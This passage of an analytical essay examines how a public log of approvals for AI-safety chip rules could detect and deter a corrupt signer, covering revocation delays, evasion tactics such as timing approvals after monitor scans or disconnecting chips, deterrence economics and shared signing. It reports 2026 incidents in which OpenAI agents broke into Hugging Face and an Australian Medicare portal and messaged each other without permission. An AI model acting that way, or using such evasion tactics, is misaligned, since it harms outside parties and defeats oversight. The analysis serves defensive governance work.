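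Judging would be harder than it was for Cloudflare, because nobody could settle the question by checking what they had ordered. In the midnight example, a program that compares the weakened specification with the previous version would find the exemption for certain chips in seconds. The reader would then need to find out who owns those chips and whether the exemption has an innocent reason, such as a laboratory needing to switch off the safeguards to test them. The authority could delay the answer by claiming that the customer's identity is confidential.

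A less obvious change could take much longer to notice. Suppose the specification applies only to programs above a certain size, and the new version measures size differently, so a dangerous program now falls just below the limit. A monitor could try to prove that every program that satisfies the new specification, *S′*, also satisfies the old one, *S*. If it finds a proof, the new specification is no weaker than the old one. If it doesn't, there may be a new gap, or the proof may be difficult to find. Any legitimate relaxation would also fail the test, so people would still have to decide whether the change was acceptable.

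Somebody could measure how well monitors notice bad approvals by planting decoys, much as *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* suggests occasional checks on hired monitors. For instance, the authority could sign an approval with a suspicious exemption for serial numbers that no manufacturer has used, which would be harmless without monitors knowing it. If nobody complained for three weeks, the authority's overseers would have a realistic figure for the delay. They would need to keep the list of decoys where the signer could not alter it afterwards, or a corrupt signer could pass off a real attempt as a test.

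### Withdrawing a bad certificate

Certificate authorities have to revoke bad certificates within fixed periods. According to Korzhitskii and colleagues, the rules in force in 2022 gave an authority 24 hours after a written request from the certificate's owner and five days after other kinds of notice. Fina met the 24-hour limit for its last three certificates.

Browsers can still accept a certificate after the authority has met the deadline for revoking it. Under the same rules, an authority publishes signed statements of whether a certificate is still good, and each statement is valid for between 8 hours and 10 days. If the statements last longer than 16 hours, the authority must publish an updated one at least 8 hours before the old one expires and within four days of issuing the old one. For a three-day statement, the update can therefore come up to 64 hours later. The update does not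 cancel the old statement, so two contradictory statements can be valid at the same time. If an authority revokes a certificate just after issuing a ten-day statement that it is good, somebody who holds that statement could go on relying on it for ten days.

Most browsers do not fully check the status of every certificate, and some rely on lists that their makers compile. This can slow revocation, because an authority's revocation may not reach a browser at all, or speed it up, because a browser maker can block a certificate without the authority. In the Fina case, Microsoft said it was blocking the certificates almost nine hours before Fina revoked them, and before Fina had explained what happened. Cloudflare still advised administrators to check their own machines, because revocation does not reach every device instantly or automatically.

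Proof-checking chips would raise two further difficulties. The first is that the authority that signed the bad approval is also the obvious body to withdraw it, and a corrupt signer would delay. The postcertificate that Korzhitskii and colleagues propose would address part of this. A certificate's owner files a dated request to revoke it in a log that the authority does not run, and the authority must act within a fixed period. If it fails to, anyone can prove it by producing the request, the proof that the log contains it and a later statement that still describes the certificate as good. The same arrangement for approvals would document a signer's delay. The second difficulty is that the chips would keep accepting the approval until they received a withdrawal from a party they were built to obey, so someone besides the signer would need the power to withdraw it.

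The other difficulty is that the data centre's operator controls the chips' connections to the outside world. People generally want their browsers to reject a fake bank, so they have no reason to block news of a revocation, but an operator who wants to run a forbidden program does have a reason, and could block it by unplugging the cable. An offline chip can detect a problem only from how long it has gone without receiving a message. If its rules expire unless someone renews them, it stops on the expiry date.

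### The midnight approval under good and poor conditions

The sum can be worked out for the approval signed at 00:00 on Monday, with invented but plausible figures.

| Step | Good case | Poor case |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | a few seconds | 24 hours |
| Notice | up to 1 hour (hourly scans) | up to 7 days (weekly scans) |
| Judge | 24 hours | 5 days |
| Revoke | 10 minutes, including delivery to the chips | 1 day |
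| Apply | included above | at once for connected chips, up to three months for others |
| Total | about 25 hours | 14 days, or up to about three and a half months |

In the good case, the log publishes the approval almost immediately and a program flags the exemption by 01:00. Reviewers spend a day finding out who owns the chips, then send out a new rule on their own authority. The chips check for new rules every ten minutes, so they reject the approval from about 01:10 on Tuesday.

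In the poor case, the log takes 24 hours to publish the approval, the traditional limit for certificate logs, and the monitors read new entries once a week. The signer knows the monitors' schedule and times the approval to appear just after a weekly check. The review takes five days and withdrawing the approval takes one more, with staff working through the weekend. Connected chips therefore stop accepting the approval two weeks after it was signed. An operator who has disconnected the chips can continue until the chips' rules expire. If those rules last three months and the chips renewed them just before the withdrawal, the window is about 104 days.

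Improving the log does little to shorten either total. In the good case, the review takes 24 of the 25 hours, so publishing in one second rather than one minute would save almost no time. In the poor case, instant publication would save one day out of fourteen, while daily scans would save six.

Even the poor case is optimistic, because it assumes that the first scan catches the approval. In the Fina case, the oldest certificate still in force went unreported for 99 days. If monitors took that long to catch a bad approval, the poor case would take 106 days instead of 14, even for connected chips. With the 181-day delay in the jabber.ru case, it would take 188. An approval log with only a few entries a month would be somewhat easier to watch than certificate logs, but the operators of jabber.ru also had only a handful of certificates to watch.

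Reversing the order of the steps would save the most time, as when Microsoft blocked Fina's certificates first and heard the explanation later. If chips suspended an approval as soon as a monitor flagged it, the delay in the good case would fall from 25 hours to about 70 minutes. But whenever somebody raised a false alarm, honest data centres would have to stop until the review ended. The midnight program can start within minutes of the signature, so it would still have run for about an hour.

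## Can the damage be done before anyone reacts?

Connected chips stop accepting the midnight approval after about 25 hours in the good case and 14 days in the poor case. Whether either is fast enough depends on what the data centre does before then.

The *time to harm*, *H*, is the time from the first use of an approval to damage that nobody can undo. If *d* is the delay between the signature and the first use, withdrawing the approval prevents the damage only if

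*W* < *d* + *H*

where *W* is the exposure window. A compulsory waiting period would work by lengthening *d*. Without one, the operator chooses *d*, and an operator who expects monitors to read the log will keep it short. In the midnight example, the operator already has the program and the proof, so *d* is a few minutes and withdrawal helps only if *W* is shorter than *H*.

### Harm that stops when the approval does

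The harm from the interception of jabber.ru grew with time, because the attacker could read messages only while sitting between the users and the servers. Investigators could confirm about 90 days of interception. If users wrote at a steady rate and the administrator had discovered and ended the interception within 25 hours, the attacker would have read about 1% of the messages sent in that period. With a 14-day window, the figure would have been about 16%. Detection could not have undone the exposure of those messages, but even slow detection would have protected most of the conversations.

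Withdrawing an approval cannot undo other kinds of harm. A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a thief copies them to a computer outside the scheme, withdrawing the approval even a minute later does not bring them back. The thief can run the model on older chips that don't check for approval. Withdrawing approval also cannot take back a pathogen design that someone has already read.

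Stolen money falls in between, because a company can compensate its customers even if it never catches the thief. The two thefts below are useful mainly as examples of how quickly a theft can happen.

### Two thefts that took a few hours

In *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million*, Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues describe an attack on users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency trading site. The site's pages loaded software from the servers of another company, Kakao. At 01:04 GMT on 3 February 2022, attackers began diverting traffic meant for those servers to their own machine. This let them obtain a certificate in Kakao's name from the authority ZeroSSL, much as the attacker on jabber.ru later did from Let's Encrypt. They could then send KLAYswap's users altered software that redirected the users' money, and browsers gave no warning.

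KLAYswap counted 407 abnormal transactions from 325 customer wallets over two hours, according to The Record's *KlaySwap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack* (2022). The losses came to 2.2 billion won, or about $1.9 million. Birge-Lee and colleagues estimate that the attackers kept about $1 million of this after fees and conversion costs. Routing records in the Internet Society's *KlaySwap* (2022) show the diversion ending at about 04:00, and the South Korean security firm S2W found that the attackers had ended it themselves. The attackers' certificates are in the public logs, but the money was gone before anyone could have investigated them.

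The second theft, six months later, has a more detailed timeline. It involved Celer Bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another. On 17 August 2022, attackers diverted traffic meant for one of its Amazon-hosted addresses and obtained a certificate for that address. The times below come from Kacherginsky's *Celer Bridge incident analysis*, written for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

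| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the certificate appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 19:39 | The diversion begins | |
| 19:42 | Observers first see the certificate | 0 |
| 19:51 | First theft | 9 minutes |
| 21:49 | Last theft | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| 21:56 | Celer warns the public | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| 22:12 | The diversion ends | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 23:08 | Amazon takes the traffic back | 3 hours 26 minutes |

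*What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, puts the end of the diversion five minutes earlier but otherwise gives the same account. The attackers took $235,000 from 32 people, one of whom lost $156,000.

A 25-hour window would have been more than ten times too long to save any of the Celer victims' money. If chips suspended approvals as soon as a monitor flagged them, the window in the good case would be about 70 minutes. An equally fast response to Celer's certificate would have come at 20:52, nearly an hour before the last theft, and would have saved some of the money. Saving all of it would have required a response within nine minutes.

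Kacherginsky also shows that on 12 August, five days before the thefts, the attackers put fraudulent contracts on ten blockchains and tested several with small sums. On 16 August they prepared the diversion. The certificate came last, so anyone who watched only the certificate logs would have had no warning during those five days.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced a similar problem for decades. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Since they cannot watch all of it continuously, they need to know how late they can detect a diversion and still leave time to respond.

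The 2001 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines *conversion time* as the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. The *detection time* is the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and it should roughly match the conversion time. The agency uses this guideline to set goals for different kinds of material, which determine how often inspectors visit.

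| Material the state starts with | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals apply to the diversion of a *significant quantity*, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, within a short time. They are meant for states where the agency has not yet concluded that all nuclear activities are peaceful. The agency can accept longer delays for states where it has reached that conclusion.

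The agency pessimistically assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process with substitute materials and finished every non-nuclear part of the weapon. The conversion time therefore covers only work that cannot start without the diverted material. The attackers on Celer Bridge similarly prepared in advance and left only the diversion, the certificate and the thefts for the last day.

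A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish its weapon parts in ten days, and an inspection system that met its one-month goal might not discover the diversion until almost three weeks after that. The conversion time doesn't include transport and assembly, so the state would need somewhat longer to have a working weapon. But the goals also don't include the time needed to respond, which for approvals means withdrawing the approval and getting the chips to apply the withdrawal. An authority that copied the nuclear rule exactly would therefore often act too late to prevent the damage.

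The IAEA moved closer to the test above in 2022, when it revised the glossary for the first time since 2001. It now defines detection time as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on the way to a weapon, such as the time from the diversion to the end of the process. It also plans inspections separately for each state.

### The conversion time of an approval

By analogy, the conversion time of an AI approval would be the time from the start of the first program that needs the approval to irreversible damage, assuming the operator has prepared everything else. An authority could sort approvals by what they allow. An approval to run a finished model without its pathogen filter would be like plutonium metal, because very little work would remain. An approval for a larger training run would be more like low-enriched uranium.

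The conversion times in the nuclear table are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions. Estimates for AI would go out of date much faster. An operator with ten times as many chips could finish a 90-day training run in about nine days, if the work divided perfectly among them. Better software would shorten the time further. The authority would have to revise its estimates regularly or limit the number of chips that any one approval covers.

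The IAEA also plans for a state that removes a little material at a time until it has enough for a weapon. A signer could likewise split a harmful change among several approvals over a year, each of which looks like routine maintenance. Monitors who compared each specification only with the previous one might not object to any of the approvals, so they would also need to compare each specification with a much older version.

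### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, give some idea of how quickly an AI system can do damage and how long people can take to notice. Only the timing is relevant here, because nobody had signed a covert approval in either case or told the agents to break into the outside systems they entered.

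In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main intrusion to between 11 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives 9 July as the start, possibly because the agents broke into a system on another company's platform that day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that the agents gained administrative control across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours.

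Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert led staff to stop the tests and investigate. The next day, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that the agents had obtained. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were dealing with the same incident. That was nine days after the main intrusion began and a week after it ended.

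OpenAI had seen earlier signs in late May, when one of its teams observed agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that behavior was. The exposure window therefore included time after someone had noticed the behavior but before anyone had judged its significance.

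The second incident took longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent accessed public and non-public files, and that investigators did not believe it had accessed personal information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the exact date.

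OpenAI says it became aware of the access in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The company was reviewing its agents' activity more widely, partly because of what had happened at Hugging Face. Finding out therefore took 44 to 74 days, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

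OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems and had records of what they did, yet detection took more than a week in one case and more than six weeks in the other. Monitors of an approval log would know which entry to examine, which OpenAI did not, but the log would contain only the specification and none of the program's activity.

### Four uses of a covert approval

The table shows whether the two exposure windows would be short enough to stop four possible uses of the midnight approval before the damage is done. The times for the query, the copying and the training run are illustrative assumptions, and the time for the cyberattack comes from the Hugging Face incident.

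| Use | Time to harm | 25-hour window | 14-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous query | Minutes | Too late | Too late |
| Cyberattack | 13 hours to 3 days | Might cut it short | Too late |
| Copying weights out | 13 minutes to 22 hours | Too late | Too late |
| Long training run | 90 days | In time, with about 1% done | In time, with about 16% done |

A *query* is a single request to a model, for example for the design of a pathogen. The model might answer in a few minutes, so even a monitor that read every log entry within the hour would be too late to stop it.

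In the Hugging Face cyberattack, a 25-hour window would not have kept the agents from gaining control of the clusters. If the agents had depended on chips that obeyed the withdrawal, it would have stopped them on the second day of the three-day intrusion. How much harm this prevents depends on whether the attacker only wants access or needs more time, for example to copy a large archive.

The time needed to *copy weights* depends on their size and the connection speed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy that out of the building in about 13 minutes, and one of 100 megabits per second in about 22 hours. The data centre could gain time by limiting its outgoing traffic. At 50 megabits per second the copy would take about 44 hours, so a 25-hour window would interrupt it a little over halfway through. For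 the copy to outlast a 14-day window, the limit would have to be below 7 megabits per second, which might be too low for ordinary business. Separate equipment would have to enforce the limit, or someone could use the covert approval to remove it. A limit would also not stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Both windows are short enough to stop the *training run* before it finishes, provided the chips are connected. An operator who disconnects them just after their rules have been renewed could have about 104 days in the poor case, enough to finish a 90-day run. Even if the run is interrupted, the operator could continue it on chips outside the scheme, because developers save copies of partly trained models at intervals.

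### Projects that take weeks

The table understates the case for the log, because few dangerous projects consist of a single step. Someone designing a weapon would probably need many queries, with failed experiments in between. According to Fortune, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents and said most of them failed. If a project needs that much trial and error, discovering the approval after a day or a week may still stop it before it succeeds.

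But those 17,600 actions took only about five days. An AI agent can make mistakes in an afternoon that would take a human team months to make. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, can also take just hours, and it may be enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

A more serious difficulty is that only the steps that need the covert approval expose the operator to detection. Suppose a project takes six weeks, and the current specification permits all of it except the last hour, when the model has to run without its pathogen filter. The operator can do the permitted work first and ask the corrupt signer for an approval only at the end, so the time to harm is one hour.

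If specification writers also forbid training on certain biological data without a further approval, the operator has to use the covert approval weeks earlier, which gives monitors weeks to find it. But legitimate researchers would then need approvals for work that is harmless in most laboratories, and the longer log would make a bad approval harder to spot.

Discovery can also help after the computation has finished. Someone with the design of a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and time to make it, and the police might reach them first. Investigators would learn from the log entry which chips the signer had exempted, but not what the program produced or who received it. For that they would need the data centre's records, which the operator would have had time to delete.

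## When does the prospect of exposure stop a signer?

No monitor could react quickly enough to stop one dangerous query, but the log could still prevent it if the signer refused to sign, knowing that people would read the entry. The decision depends on what the signer expects to gain by signing and lose by being exposed.

### What a signer weighs

The standard account of such decisions comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources in another way. Offenders need no unusual motives on this view, only different benefits and costs. Becker writes the expected value of an offence as

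*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *Y* is everything the offence brings, including satisfaction as well as money, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, *p* is the probability of conviction, and *U* measures how much the offender values a given sum. For someone who values every dollar equally, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Writing *G* for a signer's gain and *F* for the penalty, she refrains if

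*G* < *p* × *F*

If a signer has an even chance of escaping punishment, a $2 million penalty is just enough to offset a $1 million bribe. In Becker's formula, the offender keeps the bribe even if she is convicted, so a penalty equal to the bribe would leave her no worse off than if she had refused it.

The *p* in the formula is the probability of conviction, which depends on four steps. Somebody has to notice the approval, reviewers have to judge it harmful, investigators have to connect it to a person, and a court or an employer has to punish that person. A log directly improves only the chance of the first step. Suppose the log makes noticing 95% likely and the other steps have chances of 70%, 60% and 80%. Then *p* is about 32%, and the penalty has to be more than three times the gain to deter the signer. Without a log, the chance of noticing might be 10%, so *p* would be about 3% and the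 penalty would have to be about 30 times the gain. The log therefore helps a great deal, but even one that made noticing certain would raise *p* only to 34%.

Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs, makes the same point about the later steps. Openness gives people a reason to behave well if they are likely to have to answer for what they do, and a log cannot ensure that they will. The survey cites research on English local authorities, where accountability weakened after the government replaced formal audits with a duty to publish data. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, observes that anyone can monitor the certificate logs, but in effect only browser makers can punish a certificate authority. AI approvals would need someone with similar power, perhaps a chipmaker that could make its chips stop accepting the approving authority's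 key.

In Becker's model, raising the chance of conviction deters offenders more than an equal percentage increase in the penalty only if they like risk. Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that those offenders did, which would fit the view of Lord Shawness, a British judge Becker quotes, that certainty of detection is "far more important than severity of punishment". The reverse is true of people who dislike risk. Officials who have spent their careers in a cautious institution may well dislike it, so the size of the penalty would matter more for them than for burglars.

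### What delay does to the calculation

Slow detection can increase the signer's gain. Suppose the data centre's operator pays the signer $100,000 for each day the midnight approval keeps working. The table applies the 32% chance of punishment to the exposure windows worked out earlier.

| Exposure window | Signer's gain | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | $104,000 | $0.33 million |
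| 14 days | $1.4 million | $4.4 million |
| 104 days | $10.4 million | $33 million |

Delay also postpones the penalty. A signer who discounts a penalty by 20% for each year she has to wait would count one that is five years away at about a third of its size. Faster monitors would shorten the wait only a little, because investigation and trial usually take up most of it. But a delay of several months also gives a signer time to hide the money or leave the country, which lowers *p*.

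With both effects included, the signer refrains if

*G*(*W*) < *p* × *δ*^*T* × *F*

where *G*(*W*) is the gain over an exposure window *W*, *T* is the number of years until the penalty, and *δ* is the share of its weight that the penalty keeps for each year of waiting (0.8 in the example).

If the operator pays in advance for an answer to a single query, *G* does not depend on *W*, and faster detection changes only the right-hand side. Fast detection makes approval of a 90-day training run worth much less to the operator, because few people would pay much for the first 25 hours of one. In that case, the log could discourage the bribe without any threat of punishment.

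### When the signer is a state

States have no court above them that could impose *F*, so their penalty has to come from other states. Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple game to examine when two rival powers would keep an agreement to limit AI development, in *Part III* of the flexHEG reports, which covers international security. Each power can keep to the agreement or cheat in secret. Once one side detects cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to build the most powerful AI.

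The game has four quantities.

- *U*(*C*) is the value to a state of the agreement holding, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.
- *U*(*W*) is the value of winning the race and gaining a decisive advantage, measured against *U*(*C*). A value of 2 means that the state would like winning twice as much as continued cooperation.
- *P*(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war or the loss of control over AI.
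- *P*(*W*|*D*) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to cheat (to "defect").

They give both losing the race and catastrophe a value of 0. The expected value of cheating is therefore the value of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times the chance of winning. Neither side gains by cheating if

*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*) < 1

Detection speed affects *P*(*W*|*D*), the cheat's chance of winning. That chance may be close to 0.5 if the other side finds out quickly and joins the race, but much higher if the cheat builds a long lead first.

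Aarne and Petrie try a *U*(*W*) of 1.5 and a *P*(doom) of 0.1. The 1.5 is a compromise between states that want as much territory and wealth as possible, whose figure might be 2 to 10, and states that mostly want to keep what they have, whose figure would be near 1. The 0.1 is roughly in line with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher without international coordination.

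With these values, 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and cheating is worthwhile only if *P*(*W*|*D*) is above 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A state would have to believe its odds of winning were about 3 to 1. They think verification by flexHEG chips could plausibly detect cheating fast enough to make such odds very unlikely. If *U*(*W*) is 2, the threshold falls to 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and even a short head start could make cheating worthwhile.

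The inequality also implies that detection speed matters only when *x* = *U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) is between 1 and 2. If *x* is below 1, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. If *x* is above 2, cheating is worthwhile with a 50% chance of winning, so even instant detection would not deter equal rivals. For a *P*(doom) of 0.1, *x* is between 1 and 2 when *U*(*W*) is between about 1.1 and 2.2. Most of the range that Aarne and Petrie give for ambitious states is higher.

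The game makes agreements look more stable than they would be if chips enforced them. One reason, which Aarne and Petrie point out, is that a state that gets around chip-enforced rules gains a larger advantage, because its rivals' chips remain restricted. A covert approval from the state's own signing authority would be one way to do this. Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, rivals could redirect their unrestricted chips at once, but this also means that a collapse would lead to a faster and more dangerous race.

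The other feature is that Aarne and Petrie give losing a value of 0. They concede that a state would probably rather lose to another state than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold in their main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

Another assumption of the game is that any detected violation ends the agreement. A state that signed one odd approval and offered an excuse would probably face a milder response, so small violations would carry a lighter penalty than they do in the game.

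### The cheat who fears being noticed

Cryptographers have a formal description of the kind of signer whom exposure deters. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies *secure multiparty computation*, in which people who distrust one another calculate something from their combined private data without revealing it. Earlier work mostly assumed that participants either follow the procedure but try to learn extra information from it, or may do anything at all. Protection against the second kind was very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell proposed a *covert adversary*, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They think this describes many companies, political bodies and diplomats, for whom the embarrassment would be too damaging.

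Their guarantee uses a *deterrence factor*, *ε*, between 0 and 1, which is the minimum probability that the honest participants detect an attempt to cheat. In the main procedure, one participant prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation. The other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they are correct, then uses the remaining copy. With ten copies, a cheat who has altered one escapes this check one time in ten. The procedure also splits each piece of the other participant's data into several parts to block a different trick. With three copies and three-way splitting, *ε* is 0.5, and with ten of each it is about 0.9.

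A log of approvals could use the same idea where full reviews are expensive. If reviewers thoroughly examined a random half of all approvals, and the signer could not predict which, *ε* would be at most 0.5.

Aumann and Lindell acknowledge that a cheat may weigh the risk of detection against the benefits, and that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. But *ε* alone doesn't show whether that risk is high enough to deter a signer, because it includes neither the gain nor the penalty. The signer's inequality includes both. With a gain of $2 million and a penalty of $3 million, an *ε* of 0.5 is too small and 0.9 is enough, if detection always leads to punishment.

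The prospect of exposure might not stop a signer under basic covert security. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that the honest participants know someone has cheated but cannot convince a third party, such as a judge. It proposes a procedure that also gives them a certificate of the cheating that they can publish. A signed entry in an approval log already provides part of this evidence, though it does not show whether the signer was corrupt, made a mistake or had their key stolen.

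The model also leaves out delays in detection. Its honest participants detect cheating while the procedure runs, whereas the monitors of a log may take weeks. Aumann and Lindell also offer a stronger definition, under which a cheat learns nothing if the others detect the attempt. They compare the weaker definition to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest. A log without a waiting period resembles the weaker definition, since the operator keeps whatever the program has produced.

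### Penalties larger than the signer's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that liability deters less when the damages exceed an offender's assets, because a court cannot collect more than the offender has. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. For the same reason, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

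Suppose an official who owns $500,000 takes a $2 million bribe, hides it abroad and signs an approval that leads to $10 billion of damage. A court can order her to pay for all the damage, but it will collect only $500,000. Without a prison sentence, she would be $1.5 million ahead even if conviction were certain. If she would give $3 million to avoid the likely prison sentence, the total penalty is $3.5 million, which deters her only if the chance of conviction is above 57%. In the earlier example, that chance was 32%.

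This limit also means that society can't keep saving money on detection by raising penalties. In Becker's model, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine doesn't change the behaviour of offenders who are indifferent to risk. But once the fine takes everything the signer owns and the sentence is for life, only a higher chance of conviction can strengthen the deterrent. A log is therefore more useful where signers have little to lose compared with what a briber can offer.

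### Signers who are not making this choice

Someone who steals the authority's key expects little harm from exposure, because the log entry names the authority. Investigators would have to trace the theft separately, as they would without a log.

The prospect of exposure may still make the authority guard its key better, which Hicks lists among the benefits of Certificate Transparency. Shavell's analysis shows that this depends on the form of liability. For example, suppose an authority has assets of $20 million and a thief could do $100 million of damage with its key. Better protection would cost $900,000 a year and cut the annual chance of theft from 5% to 1%, which would reduce the expected damage to society by $4 million a year.

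If the authority is liable for the damage from any theft, protection reduces its expected loss by only 4% of $20 million, or $800,000. This is less than the protection costs, so the authority does not buy it. If the authority is liable only when it has neglected reasonable precautions, buying the protection removes its liability, which saves it 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, so it buys the protection. An authority with assets below $18 million would not buy the protection under either rule.

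A *coerced official* faces a penalty for refusing to sign. If her government threatens her with prison, she refuses only if the expected penalty for signing is worse. The government can carry out its threat at once, and it may control the courts that would try her for signing. Exposure could still deter the government itself if it cares what other countries think or do, and the case then becomes one of deterrence between states.

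A log cannot deter a state that expects to win before anyone can punish it. In the flexHEG game, such a state believes, rightly or wrongly, that its chance of winning is above the threshold, and it acts on that belief.

A signer who plans to act only once has no future business to protect. Much of the penalty for an exposed authority would be the loss of its position. If it earns $5 million a year and discounts future income at 10% a year, that position is worth about $50 million, which is more than most fines. An official who is about to retire or emigrate has no such stake. The size of the penalty also may not matter to someone who signs out of conviction, wants the harm itself and is ready to die for it.

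Even a few such exceptions matter, because an attacker can choose whom to approach. If any of five officials can sign alone and exposure would deter only four of them, the attacker can bribe the fifth, who may have debts or a grudge, or be leaving next month.

### When rules should come before harm

A log supports what economists call *liability*, under which people answer for harm after they cause it. The alternative, *regulation*, restricts them beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two by four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

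Applied to approvals, three of the four favour restrictions beforehand.

- *Ability to pay.* No signer could pay for a disaster, and few organisations could.
- *Escaping a lawsuit.* The victims of a pathogen might never learn that a model had helped to design it, still less which approval had allowed the model to run.
- *Running costs.* Regulators have to check every case, whereas courts deal only with those in which something has gone wrong. That usually favours liability where cases are numerous and mostly harmless, as with certificates. An authority that signs a few specifications a month could afford to have each one checked.
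- *Knowledge.* The operator knows what its program does, and the authority's staff may understand a specification better than any outside regulator. A regulator who knows less may forbid harmless approvals and allow dangerous ones. This favours liability.

In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that involve significant hazards to health or the environment, and that liability would remain useful alongside such rules. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators lack knowledge and offenders may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is often best. An authority could likewise keep its public log and add a waiting period before an approval takes effect.

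### Strengthening the deterrent

Supporters of logs can reply that the law could make it a serious crime to knowingly sign a harmful approval, whether or not anybody used it. The offence would be complete at midnight on Monday, and the log would preserve the evidence. The penalty could then come sooner, and prosecutors would not have to trace a disaster back to a signature. Criminal punishment also reaches people without money, as Shavell notes, though it is costly to society. A very harsh law might scare off honest signers, who would worry that a court could mistake an error of judgement for a crime.

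*Bonds* would make the money easier to collect. A signer, or the authority on her behalf, would deposit a sum in advance and lose it if an independent review found that she had signed a harmful approval in bad faith. She could not hide that money or take it abroad. To deter her, the bond has to exceed *G*/*p*, which can be far less than the harm. For a $2 million bribe and a 32% chance of punishment, *G*/*p* is about $6.3 million, compared with $10 billion of damage.

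But a bond deters only the person who would lose it. Few officials could deposit $6.3 million, and if the authority deposited it instead, the official would be risking her employer's money. The authority would then have a good reason to watch its staff closely. Holding employers liable for what their employees do serves the same purpose, but Shavell considers such liability useful only if the employer has assets at stake and can control the employee.

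Another option is to accept only signers with large assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out people who could safely do the work. For example, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage in the worst case but only about $100,000 on average. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily cover the average damage. For AI safety approvals, such a rule would tend to exclude universities and charities, leaving states and the largest companies.

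*Compulsory insurance* could make somebody else pay, but it can also make the insured party careless. Shavell's example is an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot observe how well the company trains its staff, the company may train them less than if its own $200 million were at risk. Insurers could inspect how an authority stores its key, so insurance might work against theft of the key. It would work poorly against bribery, which an insurer could hardly detect in time.

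*Shared signing* makes the attacker's task harder. Suppose chips accept an approval only if at least three of five officials sign it, and each official has a 10% chance of being willing to sign a harmful one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that three or more are willing is about 0.9%. A briber also has to pay at least three people, and each one approached may go to the police. If each of three officials has a 30% chance of reporting the offer, there is a 66% chance that at least one does, perhaps before anyone has signed. Shared signing can therefore lead to detection before the act, which a log cannot do.

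The calculation fails if the same pressure can act on all the officials. If there is a 5% chance that their government orders all five to sign, the probability of a harmful approval is at least 5%, however many signatures the chips require. It would be harder to coerce all the signers if they came from rival countries, such as the states that would approve flexHEG's rules.

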